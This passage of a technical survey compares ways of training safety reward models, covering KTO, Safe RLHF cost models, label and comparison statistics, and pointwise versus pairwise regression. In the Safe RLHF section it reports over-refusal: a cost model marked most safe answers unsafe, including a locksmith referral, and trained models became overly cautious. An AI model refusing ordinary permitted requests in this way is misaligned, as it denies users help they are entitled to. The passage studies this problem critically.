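A developer who only wants a safer language model can skip the separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs. It uses the Bradley-Terry loss, with the reward set to a multiple of the log ratio between the model's probability of a response and a reference model's. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) does something similar for single responses labelled desirable or undesirable. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses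 from a reference point.

With r = log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), the loss for one response is

- desirable: λ_D × (1 − σ(β(r − z)))
- undesirable: λ_U × (1 − σ(β(z − r)))

where σ is the logistic function, β controls how quickly the loss levels off, and λ_D and λ_U weight the two classes. The reference point z is the KL divergence of the trained model from the reference model, which equals the average r of the trained model's own responses. A desirable response therefore counts as a gain only if training has raised its probability by more than that average. A model that raises r indiscriminately also raises z and makes no progress.

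Because sampling responses to compute z would be slow, Ethayarajh and colleagues match each prompt in a batch with the response to the next prompt, average the log ratios, and replace a negative average with zero. This estimate is biased but takes little compute. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, keep the ordinary classifier loss but subtract from each reward the midpoint between the average rewards of good and bad examples. They prove that the classifier loss on a good and a bad response is always larger than the DPO loss on the same pair, so lowering the classifier loss also lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss. The classifier loss gave worse language models than DPO without the midpoint correction, but similar and sometimes better ones with it.

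In both methods, an r of zero means that training has not changed the probability of a response, so zero no longer separates safe responses from unsafe ones. For example, a refusal that the reference model already gave every time cannot score above zero.

KTO also corrects the model's large errors much less strongly than the classifier loss does. With β = 1, an undesirable response four points above the reference point gets a corrective push of 0.98 under the classifier loss but only 0.02 under KTO. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as protection against wrong labels, though they warn that KTO may also fail to learn from examples that are hard but necessary. If training accidentally makes a dangerous response much more likely, KTO will therefore do little to reverse the change.

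KTO matched or beat DPO in experiments with language models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. Most labels came from splitting preference pairs and marking the winner desirable and the loser undesirable. To check that KTO did not depend on pairs, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on only one response per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. This model won 63.1% of comparisons against a baseline, while the DPO model won 60.0%, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-4 judged helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness together, so the results show that single labels can train a good chatbot but do not measure its harmlessness separately.

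The default weights may also be wrong for harmlessness. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving desirable examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones, because producing good answers matters more than avoiding bad ones on most benchmarks. They suggest that giving undesirable examples more weight may work better for preventing toxicity.

### The cost model of Safe RLHF

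Annotators for *Safe RLHF* both labelled and ranked the responses, and Dai and colleagues trained their cost model on both judgements. The cost C rises with harm, so its sign is the reverse of the safety score above. For a pair in which annotators judged y_w more harmful than y_l, the loss is

−log σ(C(y_w) − C(y_l)) − log σ(s_w × C(y_w)) − log σ(s_l × C(y_l)),

where s is now +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss and the other two are classifier losses. Dai and colleagues interpret the label terms as comparisons too, with an imaginary response that lies exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. An unsafe response is more harmful than this imaginary one, and a safe response less.

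Suppose annotators labelled both responses in a pair unsafe. One cost model gives the responses costs of 2.0 and 0.5, and another gives them costs that are 3 lower, at -1.0 and -2.5.

| Loss term | Costs 2.0 and 0.5 | Costs −1.0 and −2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Label of the more harmful response | 0.13 | 1.31 |
| Label of the less harmful response | 0.47 | 2.58 |
| Total | 0.80 | 4.09 |

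The second model classifies both responses as safe. The ranking cannot reveal this mistake because the difference between the responses' scores is still 1.5, but the labels make the total loss five times as large.

The fixed zero let Dai and colleagues set a limit on harm when they trained the language model. They required an average cost of at most 0 in the first round of training and at most −3 in the next two. But a model can meet a limit on the average and still give some unsafe responses. For example, nine responses with a cost of −5 and one with a cost of +4 average −4.1, which meets the stricter limit.

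The prompts came mainly from public safety datasets, with red-teaming prompts added from the second round. The language model being trained wrote three to six responses to each prompt, and annotators compared them in pairs. Because the same model wrote the safe and unsafe responses, the cost model could not tell them apart by which model wrote them. On test data, the cost models from the three rounds ranked 74% to 76% of pairs correctly. They classified 96% of responses correctly in the first round, but only 85% and 86% in the later two. The red-teaming prompts may explain the drop, since they targeted weaknesses that the original prompts had missed.

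After three rounds, the share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts had fallen from 53.1% to 2.5%, but that result reflects the whole procedure, including the new prompts. Dai and colleagues' comparison with a safety classifier is a better test of the cost model. When they used the classifier's logits as the cost instead, harmlessness improved much less. The rankings probably helped because a label cannot distinguish between two unsafe responses, so a classifier gives little guidance on what would be less bad to a language model that still produces mostly unsafe text.

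Pandit and colleagues argue that the rankings can push a safe response's cost above zero. When both responses in a pair are safe, the pairwise term still raises the cost of the one ranked more harmful, and five responses yield ten pairs but only five labels. Whether the cost ends up above zero depends on how many times the loss counts each label. Suppose five safe responses all start at a cost of zero. The four pairs containing the one ranked most harmful each push its cost up by 0.5, or 2.0 in total, and its label pushes the cost down by 0.5. If the label counts once, the cost rises. But Dai and colleagues' loss includes both labels in every pair, so this label counts four times and the pushes initially cancel. As the other four costs fall, the upward push weakens, so this cost falls too. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), an extension to images, has an adjustable weight on the label terms, which would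 offer another way to strengthen them.

Pandit and colleagues' experimental results are more troubling for Safe RLHF. On responses to 1,000 prompts, the Safe RLHF cost model marked only 94 as safe, and human experts agreed with 86 of those. Pandit and colleagues' own model, trained on labels alone, marked 786 as safe, and the experts agreed with 714. The Safe RLHF model also scored a reply that advised calling a locksmith as unsafe, apparently because it mentioned lock-picking. But the two models differed in their training data and definition of "unsafe" as well as their loss, and the test prompts came from Pandit and colleagues' own collection, so the experiment cannot show that the pairwise term caused the errors.

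A cost model that calls most safe answers unsafe would encourage over-refusal. Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) report in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* that Safe RLHF can make models too cautious. GPT-4o rated it the least helpful of five methods on Mistral-7B, but it came second for helpfulness on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, so the problem is not inevitable.

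### A few pairs and many single responses

Labelling thousands of responses is expensive even when nobody has to compare them. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) uses a small set of ranked pairs to label a large set of single responses automatically. The reward is the language model's log-probability for a response, divided by the response's length and multiplied by a constant. The method estimates how the rewards of winning and losing responses are distributed, then chooses the threshold that would misclassify the fewest responses. If the winners' rewards follow a bell curve centred on 2.0 and the losers' rewards follow one centred on 0, both with a standard deviation of 1, the threshold is 1.0 and about 16% of each group is misclassified.

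An unlabelled response counts as a winner if its reward is above the threshold and as a loser if it is below. As in Safe RLHF, training compares each response with an imaginary one, whose reward here is set at the threshold. Training starts with all the weight on the human-ranked pairs and gradually shifts it to the automatic labels, updating the threshold as the rewards change.

A Mistral model trained with 611 ranked pairs and 20,786 single responses won 26.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instructions, after correcting for length. The best competing method reached 18.2% with the same pairs and 19.1% with ten times as many. On Llama 3, the method had almost no advantage with 611 pairs. In a toy experiment, it reached 76% accuracy with ten pairs when half the preference labels were reversed. Such labels contain no information about which response is better, so this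 result is hard to attribute to the threshold.

The main experiments did not test harmlessness, and the method would need to be changed for it. If many of the pairs contain two harmful responses, the less harmful ones count as winners and lower the threshold. Setting the threshold with a few hundred responses labelled safe or unsafe would avoid this.

### How safety labels go wrong

Annotators differ in how much risk they tolerate. Suppose an annotator calls a response safe with probability σ(r − t), where r is the response's reward and t is the annotator's threshold. For a response with r = 1, a lenient annotator with t = 0 says "safe" 73% of the time and a strict one with t = 2 only 27%. The threshold cancels out when one person compares two responses, but it remains in single labels. If the strict annotator labels most of the answers to medical questions, the classifier learns to score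 medical answers as less safe than they are.

*Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) gives an example of such a difference. Of 76 responses that an automated judge had called unsafe, three human annotators called 7, 5 and 15 safe. Of 76 that it had called safe, they called only 1, 0 and 3 unsafe. Random errors would not be so lopsided, so the judge was probably applying a stricter threshold than the annotators. Replacing people with language models does not remove the problem. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of models gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of samples from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset.

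The usual remedy is to screen annotators and collect several labels per response. Dai and colleagues screened about 200 candidates and kept 70, who had all matched the researchers' answers at least 90% of the time. Averaging more labels reduces noise but hides lasting disagreement. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) cites a safety dataset with 123 ratings per item in which agreement was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The paper models groups of annotators separately, but demographics predicted the safety ratings only weakly. According to *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026), earlier studies found that moral values and individual rating habits predict safety labels better than demographics do, but are costly to collect.

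Guidelines can also change as a project settles borderline cases, so the same response may get one label in January and another in June. Dai and colleagues discussed annotators' questions in frequent meetings, sometimes daily, and checked at least 10% of every batch, accepting it only if agreement reached 90%. Such checks keep annotators close to the researchers' current standard but cannot detect changes in it. A developer can detect those changes by having annotators relabel a fixed sample at intervals. Merging datasets creates the same inconsistency immediately. Pandit and colleagues label as unsafe any information that could help with wrongdoing, whatever the user's intent, so their zero may not match that of a dataset with a narrower rule.

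Unsafe responses are also scarce, because most current models refuse most harmful requests. In a collection of 42,000 prompts and responses, *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) found that even the worst model family gave harmful responses only 5.55% of the time on average. If 5% of the examples are unsafe, a classifier that labels everything safe is 95% accurate. Developers can add unsafe examples through red-teaming or give the existing ones more weight. Weighting each unsafe example 19 times as heavily as a safe one would balance the classes, but a response with a score of zero would then have a 5% chance of being unsafe in the original mix instead of 50%. That may be a sensible safety margin if the developer knows about it.

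The labels may also mostly reflect how dangerous the prompt is. If 90% of responses to dangerous prompts are unsafe and 90% of responses to ordinary prompts are safe, a classifier can reach 90% accuracy from the prompts alone. It would be useless as a reward model because it would give every response to a prompt the same score. The shortcut also fails on other data. On 1,050 audited examples, *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* found that labels for the prompt alone matched labels for the prompt and response together only 57% to 63% of the time, depending on the judge.

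The most direct remedy is to collect safe and unsafe responses to the same prompts. When that is impractical, developers can reweight the examples, as Jung and colleagues do. They train a small classifier to predict from the prompt alone whether an example is good or bad, then use its predictions to make each kind of prompt equally common in both groups. If questions about explosives make up 60% of the unsafe examples and 10% of the safe ones, each unsafe example about explosives gets a weight of one sixth. Reweighting cannot help with prompts that have no safe responses, because their weight would fall to zero. To check whether the safety classifier still relies on the prompt, a developer can use a test from *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) in which the response repeats the harmful request. Such a response gives the user no new information, so a classifier that labels it unsafe is probably relying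 on the topic.

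## Theory: what one judgement reveals about the reward

Random mistakes average out as a dataset of judgements grows, but if two reward functions predict exactly the same judgements, no amount of data can show which one is right. Theorists therefore study separately what a kind of judgement could determine about the reward with unlimited data and how many judgements it takes to get close to that limit.

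### What unlimited data would determine

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) groups together reward functions that would produce identical data, so the data can never distinguish between them. This does no harm if every function in a group leads to the same result in the developer's application. The paper's theorems cover tasks with many steps, but become much simpler when the whole task is one prompt and one response.

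If judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, unlimited comparisons of responses to the same prompt give the exact probability that a judge prefers one response to another, and therefore the difference between their rewards. The part of the reward that depends only on the prompt remains unknown. Skalse and colleagues also allow comparisons between different starting points (here, different prompts). Comparing across prompts would leave only one unknown constant for the whole dataset, but a judge would have to decide, for example, whether a vague answer about explosives is worse than a callous answer about a divorce.

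Pairwise comparisons reveal the size of a reward difference only through the judges' inconsistency. If judges choose a refusal over a compliant response 82% of the time, the refusal's reward is 1.5 points higher, assuming logistic noise. If they choose it every time, any positive difference fits, and the data determine only the order. Noisy comparisons can therefore reveal more than error-free ones, but only if the noise has the assumed form. A 99.9% preference implies a reward difference 4.6 times as large as an 82% preference does under logistic noise, but only 3.4 times as large under normally distributed noise. The assumed form matters most for clear violations, on which judges almost always agree.

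Labels determine the reward minus the annotator's threshold. If all annotators apply the same threshold to every prompt, zero has the same meaning across prompts and no prompt-only term remains. If they are stricter about some topics than others, the threshold is an unknown prompt-only term t(x), and labels determine only r(x,y) − t(x). Labels therefore fix the level of the reward only to the extent that annotators hold all prompts to the same standard.

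Demonstrations also leave unknown a term that depends only on the prompt, as the log-ratio formula showed. Skalse and colleagues prove the equivalent result for demonstrators whose choices become exponentially more likely as the reward rises. This result depends on that model of the demonstrator. If demonstrators instead always give the best response, their demonstrations reveal only which response is best. Safety staff who follow a rule to refuse every bomb-making request are closer to this second case. Their refusals don't reveal whether the reward ranks deflection above or below compliance.

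### When the level matters

The level does not matter when a developer only needs to choose between responses to the same prompt. In best-of-N sampling, a prompt-only term shifts all N scores by the same amount, so the highest-scoring response stays the same. A prompt-only term also does not change the result of RLHF, because the language model cannot change which prompt it receives. But RLHF does depend on the sizes of the reward differences, since doubling them moves the language model further from the reference model.

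A refusal threshold depends on the reward's absolute level, which same-prompt comparisons do not determine. Suppose a reward model trained only on such comparisons gives the best available answer about medication doses a score of −0.5 and the best available answer about poisons 0.8. A filter with its threshold at zero would block the medication answer and allow the poison answer, even though the scores do not show which is more dangerous.

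A limit on average harm, like the one in *Safe RLHF*, needs fewer labels than a filter on individual responses. Adding a prompt-only term to the cost changes the average cost by the average of that term, a single number that a developer could estimate from a fairly small sample of labels. A filter needs the right correction for every prompt, which takes labels on every kind of prompt.

### What Bradley-Terry training recovers

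These results assume that some true reward generated the judgements. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the dataset instead. Suppose someone draws the chosen response from one distribution, p₊, and the rejected response independently from another, p₋. Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training with unlimited data then recovers

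r(x,y) = log(p₊(y|x) / p₋(y|x)),

plus a prompt-only term. The reward measures how much more common a response is among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. This is the same kind of log ratio as the one inferred from demonstrations, so arranging the examples in pairs does not protect against heterogeneity.

The score also depends on how the developer built the pairs. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, analyse datasets in which the chosen response is the best of N samples. In the simplest case, the rejected response is an independent sample from the same language model. When each individual response is rare, the learned reward is approximately (N − 1) × log F plus a constant, where F is the share of the model's responses that are no better than the one being scored. A response better than 90% of the others then outscores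 one better than 50% by about 0.59 if N is 2, 1.76 if N is 4 and 8.8 if N is 16. All three reward models rank the two responses correctly, but the predicted probability that a judge prefers the better one rises from 64% when N is 2 to more than 99.9% when N is 16. Training a language model on each reward model with the same KL penalty would therefore give very different results, although the responses are equally good in all three cases.

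Developers more often take the rejected response from the same N samples, choosing either a random loser or the worst of the batch. The chosen response then always ranks above the rejected one, so the data contain only their order. An unrestricted reward model could keep lowering its loss by widening the gap between each pair's rewards indefinitely. Pukdee and colleagues show that if the rewards have a fixed limit, the learned differences approach those of the simpler case as N grows.

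The way people write the responses can also break the independence condition, for example when an editor turns an unsafe answer into a safe one. Training then finds the Bradley-Terry model whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones, giving most weight to the most frequent pairs. In a simulation by Pukdee and colleagues with about 131,000 comparisons, the average error in predicted preference probabilities was 0.028 when the Bradley-Terry model was right and 0.066 when it was wrong. More comparisons would reduce the first error towards zero, but not the second.

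### How many bits an answer contains

The entropy of a judgement measures how hard it is to predict. A fair coin flip has 1 bit of entropy. If 5% of responses are unsafe, a safe/unsafe label has at most 0.29 bits, because "safe" is nearly always the right guess. A comparison that either response is equally likely to win has 1 bit, so it might seem worth more than three labels.

But an answer can also be unpredictable because the annotator is guessing. An annotator who flips a coin produces 1 bit of entropy per comparison and no information about the responses. The information in an answer is its entropy minus the entropy that would remain if the truth were already known. If annotators make random mistakes 10% of the time, the entropy of a label rises from 0.29 to 0.58 bits, because false alarms make "unsafe" more common, while its information falls to 0.12 bits. A comparison still has 1 bit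 of entropy but now contains 0.53 bits of information.

Comparisons lose this advantage if people find them harder. At an error rate of 25%, a balanced comparison contains 0.19 bits. Anthropic's researchers agreed with crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons. If the researchers had always been right, a crowdworker's answer would have contained about 0.05 bits, less than half as much as a label with a 10% error rate.

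The two kinds of judgement also provide information about different things. If 5% of responses are unsafe and a developer pairs them at random, about 90% of the pairs contain two safe responses. Those comparisons teach the reward model which safe response people prefer, perhaps for its tone. Only 9.5% of the pairs directly contrast a safe response with an unsafe one, and 0.25% contain two unsafe ones. Red-teaming changes these proportions, which is one reason to look at a dataset's composition before counting its comparisons.

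### How precisely an answer measures a difference

Fisher information measures how precisely an unknown quantity can be estimated from a judgement. For a yes-or-no answer with logistic noise, it is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of "yes". The variance of an estimate from n independent judgements is the inverse of their total information, 1/(np(1 − p)).

One comparison measures the difference between two rewards directly, so its variance is 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the Bradley-Terry probability σ(r(A) − r(B)). With labels, an annotator judges A and B separately. The two variances add:

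1/(p_A(1 − p_A)) + 1/(p_B(1 − p_B)),

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities that the annotator calls each response safe. The table assumes that the logistic noise is equally large in both tasks.

| Logits of A and B | Situation | Variance from one comparison | Variance from two labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | Both borderline | 4 | 8 |
| 4 and 3.5 | Both clearly safe, nearly tied | 4.3 | 92 |
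| 4 and −4 | One clearly safe, one clearly unsafe | 2,980 | 113 |

Comparisons are much better than labels at separating two clearly safe responses. Annotators would call each response safe at least 97% of the time, so the two would almost always get the same label, but 62% of judges would prefer A. The calculation is the same for two clearly unsafe responses with logits of −3.5 and −4. This may be why the rankings helped the cost model in *Safe RLHF*.

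For a clear violation, labels measure the difference in reward far more precisely than comparisons do. A judge would choose the unsafe response only about once in 3,000 comparisons, and until that happens the data are consistent with any large difference. A few comparisons are still enough to show which response is better, which is all that best-of-N sampling needs. But a developer who wants to know how large the difference is, or whether the worse response is unacceptable, learns much more from labels.

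The assumption of equal noise favours comparisons. If a judge misperceives each response independently, a comparison includes two misperceptions and a label only one. The noise in a comparison would then be about 1.4 times as large, and its three variances would be roughly 8, 8.3 and 580. Comparisons would no longer have an advantage for borderline responses, but they would still be much better for the near-tie and worse for the clear violation.

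The table's match of two labels to one comparison is fair if reading takes most of the time, since the annotator reads two responses either way. If deciding takes most of the time, two labels take as long as two comparisons, which halves the comparisons' variances to 2, 2.1 and 1,490. Labels still have a much lower variance on the clear violation. Annotators can also get more information from each reading by ranking several responses at once. A ranking of four responses contains up to 4.6 bits, because there are 24 possible orders, while four labels contain at most 4 bits, and only 1.1 if 5% of responses are unsafe. The six pairs in such a ranking are not independent, so a developer who counts them as six separate judgements overestimates the amount of data.

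All these figures are for two responses in isolation, but a reward model learns from features that many responses share. The value of a comparison therefore also depends on the other comparisons in the dataset. Pukdee and colleagues measure this with what they call connectivity, which is low if two reward functions can agree on nearly all the compared pairs but disagree about the responses that the reward model will later score.

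They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on general instructions from one of the four, UltraFeedback. A golden reward model labelled the test pairs. The model trained on UltraFeedback's own pairs ranked 82.2% of test pairs correctly. Models trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons, reached 74.0% and 74.8%. These two datasets also had much lower connectivity to the test, 3.3 and 0.85 respectively, compared with 9.0 for UltraFeedback (in units of 0.0001). By the same argument, a large dataset of general preferences would probably be a poor source for a harmlessness reward, but the experiment included no safety test.

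### Pointwise and difference losses on the same scores

A developer who has a numerical score for every response can fit either the scores themselves or the differences between them. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares these two options. Its dataset has N_x prompts with N_a responses each, or N = N_x × N_a scores in total. Value regression fits each score separately with squared-error loss. Value difference regression takes every pair of responses to the same prompt and minimises the squared error of the predicted score difference.

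The comparison depends on their assumption about the true scores:

r(x,y) = f(x,y) + b(x).

The reward model can represent f exactly, but b(x) can be any function of the prompt alone and may be too complicated for the model to represent. For example, b(x) could be a rater's habit of giving low scores to every response to prompts about weapons. Subtracting one response's score from another's for the same prompt removes b(x).

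Suppose that a refusal always deserves 2 points and a compliant response 0. Half the prompts are dangerous and half are ordinary, and raters subtract 3 points from every response to a dangerous prompt and add 3 to every response to an ordinary one. The language model refuses 80% of dangerous prompts and 20% of ordinary ones. Refusals then average 0.2 points and compliant responses 1.8, because most refusals are responses to dangerous prompts. A pointwise reward model whose only input is whether the response refuses will therefore score refusals 1.6 points below compliance. Difference regression compares responses to the same prompt, so it recovers the correct 2-point advantage for refusing.

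A reward model that also reads the prompt could learn b(x) and avoid this mistake. Modern reward models are language models that read the prompt, so the benefit of difference regression depends on how badly they represent the raters' habits. Lee and colleagues leave testing their assumption on language models to future work.

### What the bounds promise

Lee and colleagues first consider a reward model chosen from M candidate functions. They bound the squared error after subtracting each prompt's average error, so that only mistakes about differences between responses count. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of pointwise regression is at most

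2ε + [(22F² + 4F × R)/N_x + 18σ²/N] × log(M/δ),

and that of difference regression is at most

(8/3) × [7F²/N_x + (12σ² + 8F × R)/N] × log(2M/δ).

Here ε is the smallest mean squared error any candidate can achieve on the true scores, F is the largest value any candidate can output, R is the largest possible observed score, and σ² is an upper bound on the variance of the noise in the scores.

As the developer collects more data, the pairwise bound falls to zero, but the pointwise bound never falls below 2ε. In the refusal example, 2ε is 11.5. The actual error of the pointwise fit is about 2.1, so the bound is loose, but more data would not remove that error.

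Extra responses per prompt also reduce the difference bound more than the pointwise bound. F × R is divided by the number of prompts in the pointwise bound and by the total number of scores in the difference bound. For example, with F = 1, R = 10, σ² = 1, ε = 0, δ = 0.05, 10,000 prompts and 1,000 candidate functions, eight responses per prompt give bounds of 0.064 for pointwise regression and 0.052 for difference regression. With 64 responses per prompt, the bounds are 0.062 and 0.024. More responses barely reduce the pointwise bound because they give no information about prompts outside the dataset.

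A smaller upper bound does not prove that a method is better, so Lee and colleagues also construct a case in which pointwise regression keeps choosing worse responses even with unlimited prompts. In the same case, the probability that difference regression makes no mistakes quickly approaches one.

### When subtraction throws away useful information

Neither method is always better when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Difference regression still removes the error caused by b(x), but it can make the estimate noisier.

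One of Lee and colleagues' examples has a single feature, equal to 1 for a common response and 2 for a rare one, and a reward of w times the feature. If b(x) is zero, every score of a common response is an estimate of w, so pointwise regression can learn w without any scores of rare responses. The difference between the scores of two common responses is only noise. Difference regression therefore learns only from pairs that contain one response of each kind, which make up about 2% of pairs if 1% of responses are rare. In another example, the rare feature belongs to the prompt, and pointwise regression has the worse bound. Subtraction removes that feature, which does not affect the choice between responses.

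They tested this trade-off in a simulation with 200 prompts and eight scored responses per prompt. The best response depended on one two-valued feature, and most responses to a prompt had the same value of that feature. Regret is how far the chosen response's true reward falls below the best available. The table shows the regret of pointwise regression minus that of difference regression, so negative numbers favour pointwise regression. The size of b(x) is given on a scale where a typical true reward is 1.

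| Share of responses with the less common value | No b(x) | b(x) of size 0.25 | b(x) of size 0.5 | b(x) of size 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.8390 | −0.8330 | −0.8154 | −0.5686 |
| 2% | −0.0040 | +0.0014 | +0.0188 | +0.2485 |
| 20% | −0.0002 | +0.0019 | +0.0090 | +0.1250 |
| 50% | −0.0001 | 0.0000 | +0.0002 | +0.0045 |

With no prompt-only term, pointwise regression was better, but only slightly unless the less common value never appeared. At a share of 2%, about 15% of prompts had at least one response with that value, which was enough to make difference regression better once b(x) was large. At 0%, difference regression had nothing to learn from, but pointwise regression still worked because it could compare scores across prompts that favoured different values.

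The 0% row is the most relevant to harmlessness. If a language model always refuses a certain kind of request, comparing its responses to the same prompt can't show how much better refusing is than complying. The developer must either get compliant responses to those requests from another source, which risks heterogeneity, or rely on scores from other prompts, which may contain a different b(x).

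Lee and colleagues also used real language-model responses, generating 1,000 with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for each of 1,000 prompts from chat, mathematics, code and summarisation datasets. They scored the responses with three golden reward models in turn, fitted linear reward models on 800 of the prompts and used these to choose responses to the other 200. With 64 or more scored responses per prompt, difference regression had lower regret under all three golden reward models. With 512, it reduced regret by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. With fewer than 64, it had no consistent advantage. A typical preference dataset has only two responses per prompt.

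In a smaller test, the reward models guided a search for solutions to 100 competition problems. With a linear reward model, the pairwise version solved one more problem than the pointwise version, and with a small neural network it solved three more. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

These results compare losses, not ways of collecting data. Both methods receive the same numerical scores, such as 4.1 for A and 3.6 for B, while a human comparison would record only that A won. The results give a developer who already has scores a reason to consider training on differences, but they do not show that annotators should compare responses instead of labelling them. Subtraction also removes the reward's level along with b(x), so a developer who needs a refusal threshold would have to estimate that level separately.

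### Ratings that distort the reward

Raters can also distort scores in ways that subtraction does not remove. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, assume that a rater's average score rises with the true reward but not in proportion to it. In their main example, true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the average score is the true reward squared. Two poor responses with true rewards of 0.1 and 0.2 get average scores of 0.01 and 0.04, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.10 to 0.03.

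The distortion preserves the order, so enough ratings of every response would still identify the best one, but it slows learning. Ji and colleagues study an algorithm that averages the ratings of each response, subtracts a penalty for uncertainty and chooses the response with the highest result. They prove that in the squared example, with n ratings spread evenly over all responses, the algorithm's expected loss of reward can shrink no faster than n^(−1/4). For comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model without distortion, they give a method whose loss shrinks as n^(−1/2). At these rates, cutting the loss to a tenth would take 10,000 times as many ratings but only 100 times as many comparisons.

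Comparisons do better here because the theorem assumes that judges compare undistorted rewards. Ji and colleagues check this by giving both kinds of judgement the same distortion. In a simple case with two responses and average ratings between 0 and 1, finding the better response takes fewer than 0.25σ² times as many ratings as comparisons, where σ² measures the noise in the ratings. Ratings therefore need fewer judgements whenever σ² is 4 or less. Their advantage is larger when measured by the number of responses read, since each comparison requires reading two.

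Ji and colleagues conclude that human comparisons are probably less biased than ratings, because comparisons have worked so well in practice. This is reasonable, but it infers the theory's assumption from the success that the theory was meant to explain. Better data or more work on pairwise methods could also explain that success.

They prove another negative result for ratings that is less relevant to safety labels. If the dataset is guaranteed to include only the best responses and has few ratings of some others, the algorithm can keep choosing a bad response however much data it gets. The proof relies on noise that occasionally produces enormous ratings, which can make a rarely rated response look excellent. A five-point scale or a safe/unsafe label cannot produce such ratings.

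The slower learning rate is more relevant. The share of annotators who call a response safe is a distorted version of the reward because it flattens out near 0% and 100%. Using a classifier's logit instead of its probability undoes this distortion if the noise is logistic, but it cannot recover the lost precision. This is why two labels gave a variance of 92 for the two clearly safe responses.

### When the strength of a preference is only noise

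Developers can also ask judges how much better the winner is, but Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025) prove in *When Less Is More* that this can make rankings worse. They compare graded answers, such as "slightly better" and "much better", with the same answers reduced to a win or a loss. They add up each item's results and rank the item with the higher total first.

Suppose 60% of judges prefer A to B, and each judge also gives the winner a margin from 1 to 4, with every margin equally likely. After 100 comparisons, counting wins ranks the two responses incorrectly about 2.1% of the time. Adding up the margins ranks them incorrectly about 3.2% of the time, because a few judges who happen to choose 4 can outweigh a larger number who choose 1.

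The result depends on Xu and colleagues' assumption that the margin is unrelated to the true difference between the responses. Under this assumption, a judge who prefers A is no more likely to say "much better" when A is far better than when the two are almost tied. The margins are then pure noise, so discarding them helps. Even so, the advantage of counting wins is certain only with enough comparisons. In their simulations with two items, the advantage appeared only above a certain number of comparisons, which was smaller when the items were further apart.

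The harm also comes partly from the algorithm, which treats each margin as accurate. Under the same assumption, a statistical model that estimated how informative the margins were would learn to give them no weight, and would do no worse than one trained on wins alone.

The assumption seems unlikely to hold for harmlessness, because most judges would presumably see a larger gap between a refusal and a working recipe for explosives than between two refusals. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, adding the strength of each preference to the Bradley-Terry loss improved accuracy on safety, so those judges' margins probably contained information. It did not improve average accuracy across all categories, which suggests that margins may be worth collecting only for some qualities.

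## Simulated annotators: training on labels against training on pairs

In theory, neither a pairwise nor a pointwise loss is always better, so choosing between them requires experiments. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) report more than 12,000 training runs on harmlessness and helpfulness in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, the conference version of their paper on the Bradley-Terry model. They used existing reward models in place of human annotators. Classifiers trained on separate responses usually beat Bradley-Terry models, except when the annotations were very accurate.

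### Why the right order may be enough

Best-of-N sampling needs only a correct ranking. Sun and colleagues call this property order consistency. For any two responses, the learned reward r̂ and the true reward r must agree on which is better:

(r̂(A) − r̂(B)) × (r(A) − r(B)) > 0.

Bradley-Terry training works towards this through score differences, and the classifier trained on split pairs works towards it one response at a time. A classifier that gets both responses in a pair right has also ordered them correctly, so every ordering mistake involves at least one classification mistake:

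P(pair misordered) ≤ P(winner misclassified) + P(loser misclassified).

The paper states this inequality for correct answers, where it is true but guarantees nothing. The version for mistakes justifies the method. If a classifier misclassifies 10% of winners and 15% of losers, it misorders at most 25% of pairs. The true figure may be much lower, because a classifier that gives a winner a logit of −1 and a loser a logit of −3 misclassifies the winner but still orders the pair correctly.

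*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) makes a similar argument for numerical scores, showing that reducing the squared error of individual scores also lowers an upper bound on misordering. The error in a score difference is the difference between two individual errors, so its mean square is at most four times as large as that of the individual errors. If scores are typically off by 0.2, differences are typically off by at most 0.4. Accurate differences do not guarantee accurate scores, however, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the differences unchanged.

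Annotators also make mistakes. Sun and colleagues assume that annotators are never worse than chance and do better as the gap between two responses widens. Under these assumptions, the ordering that agrees with the annotators most often is the true one. The paper also proves a lower bound on how often a reward model orders responses correctly, but only for a model that agrees with more than 85% of the annotations. No model can predict random mistakes, so the annotators would have to be wrong less than 15% of the time. In the main experiments, they were wrong about 30% of the time.

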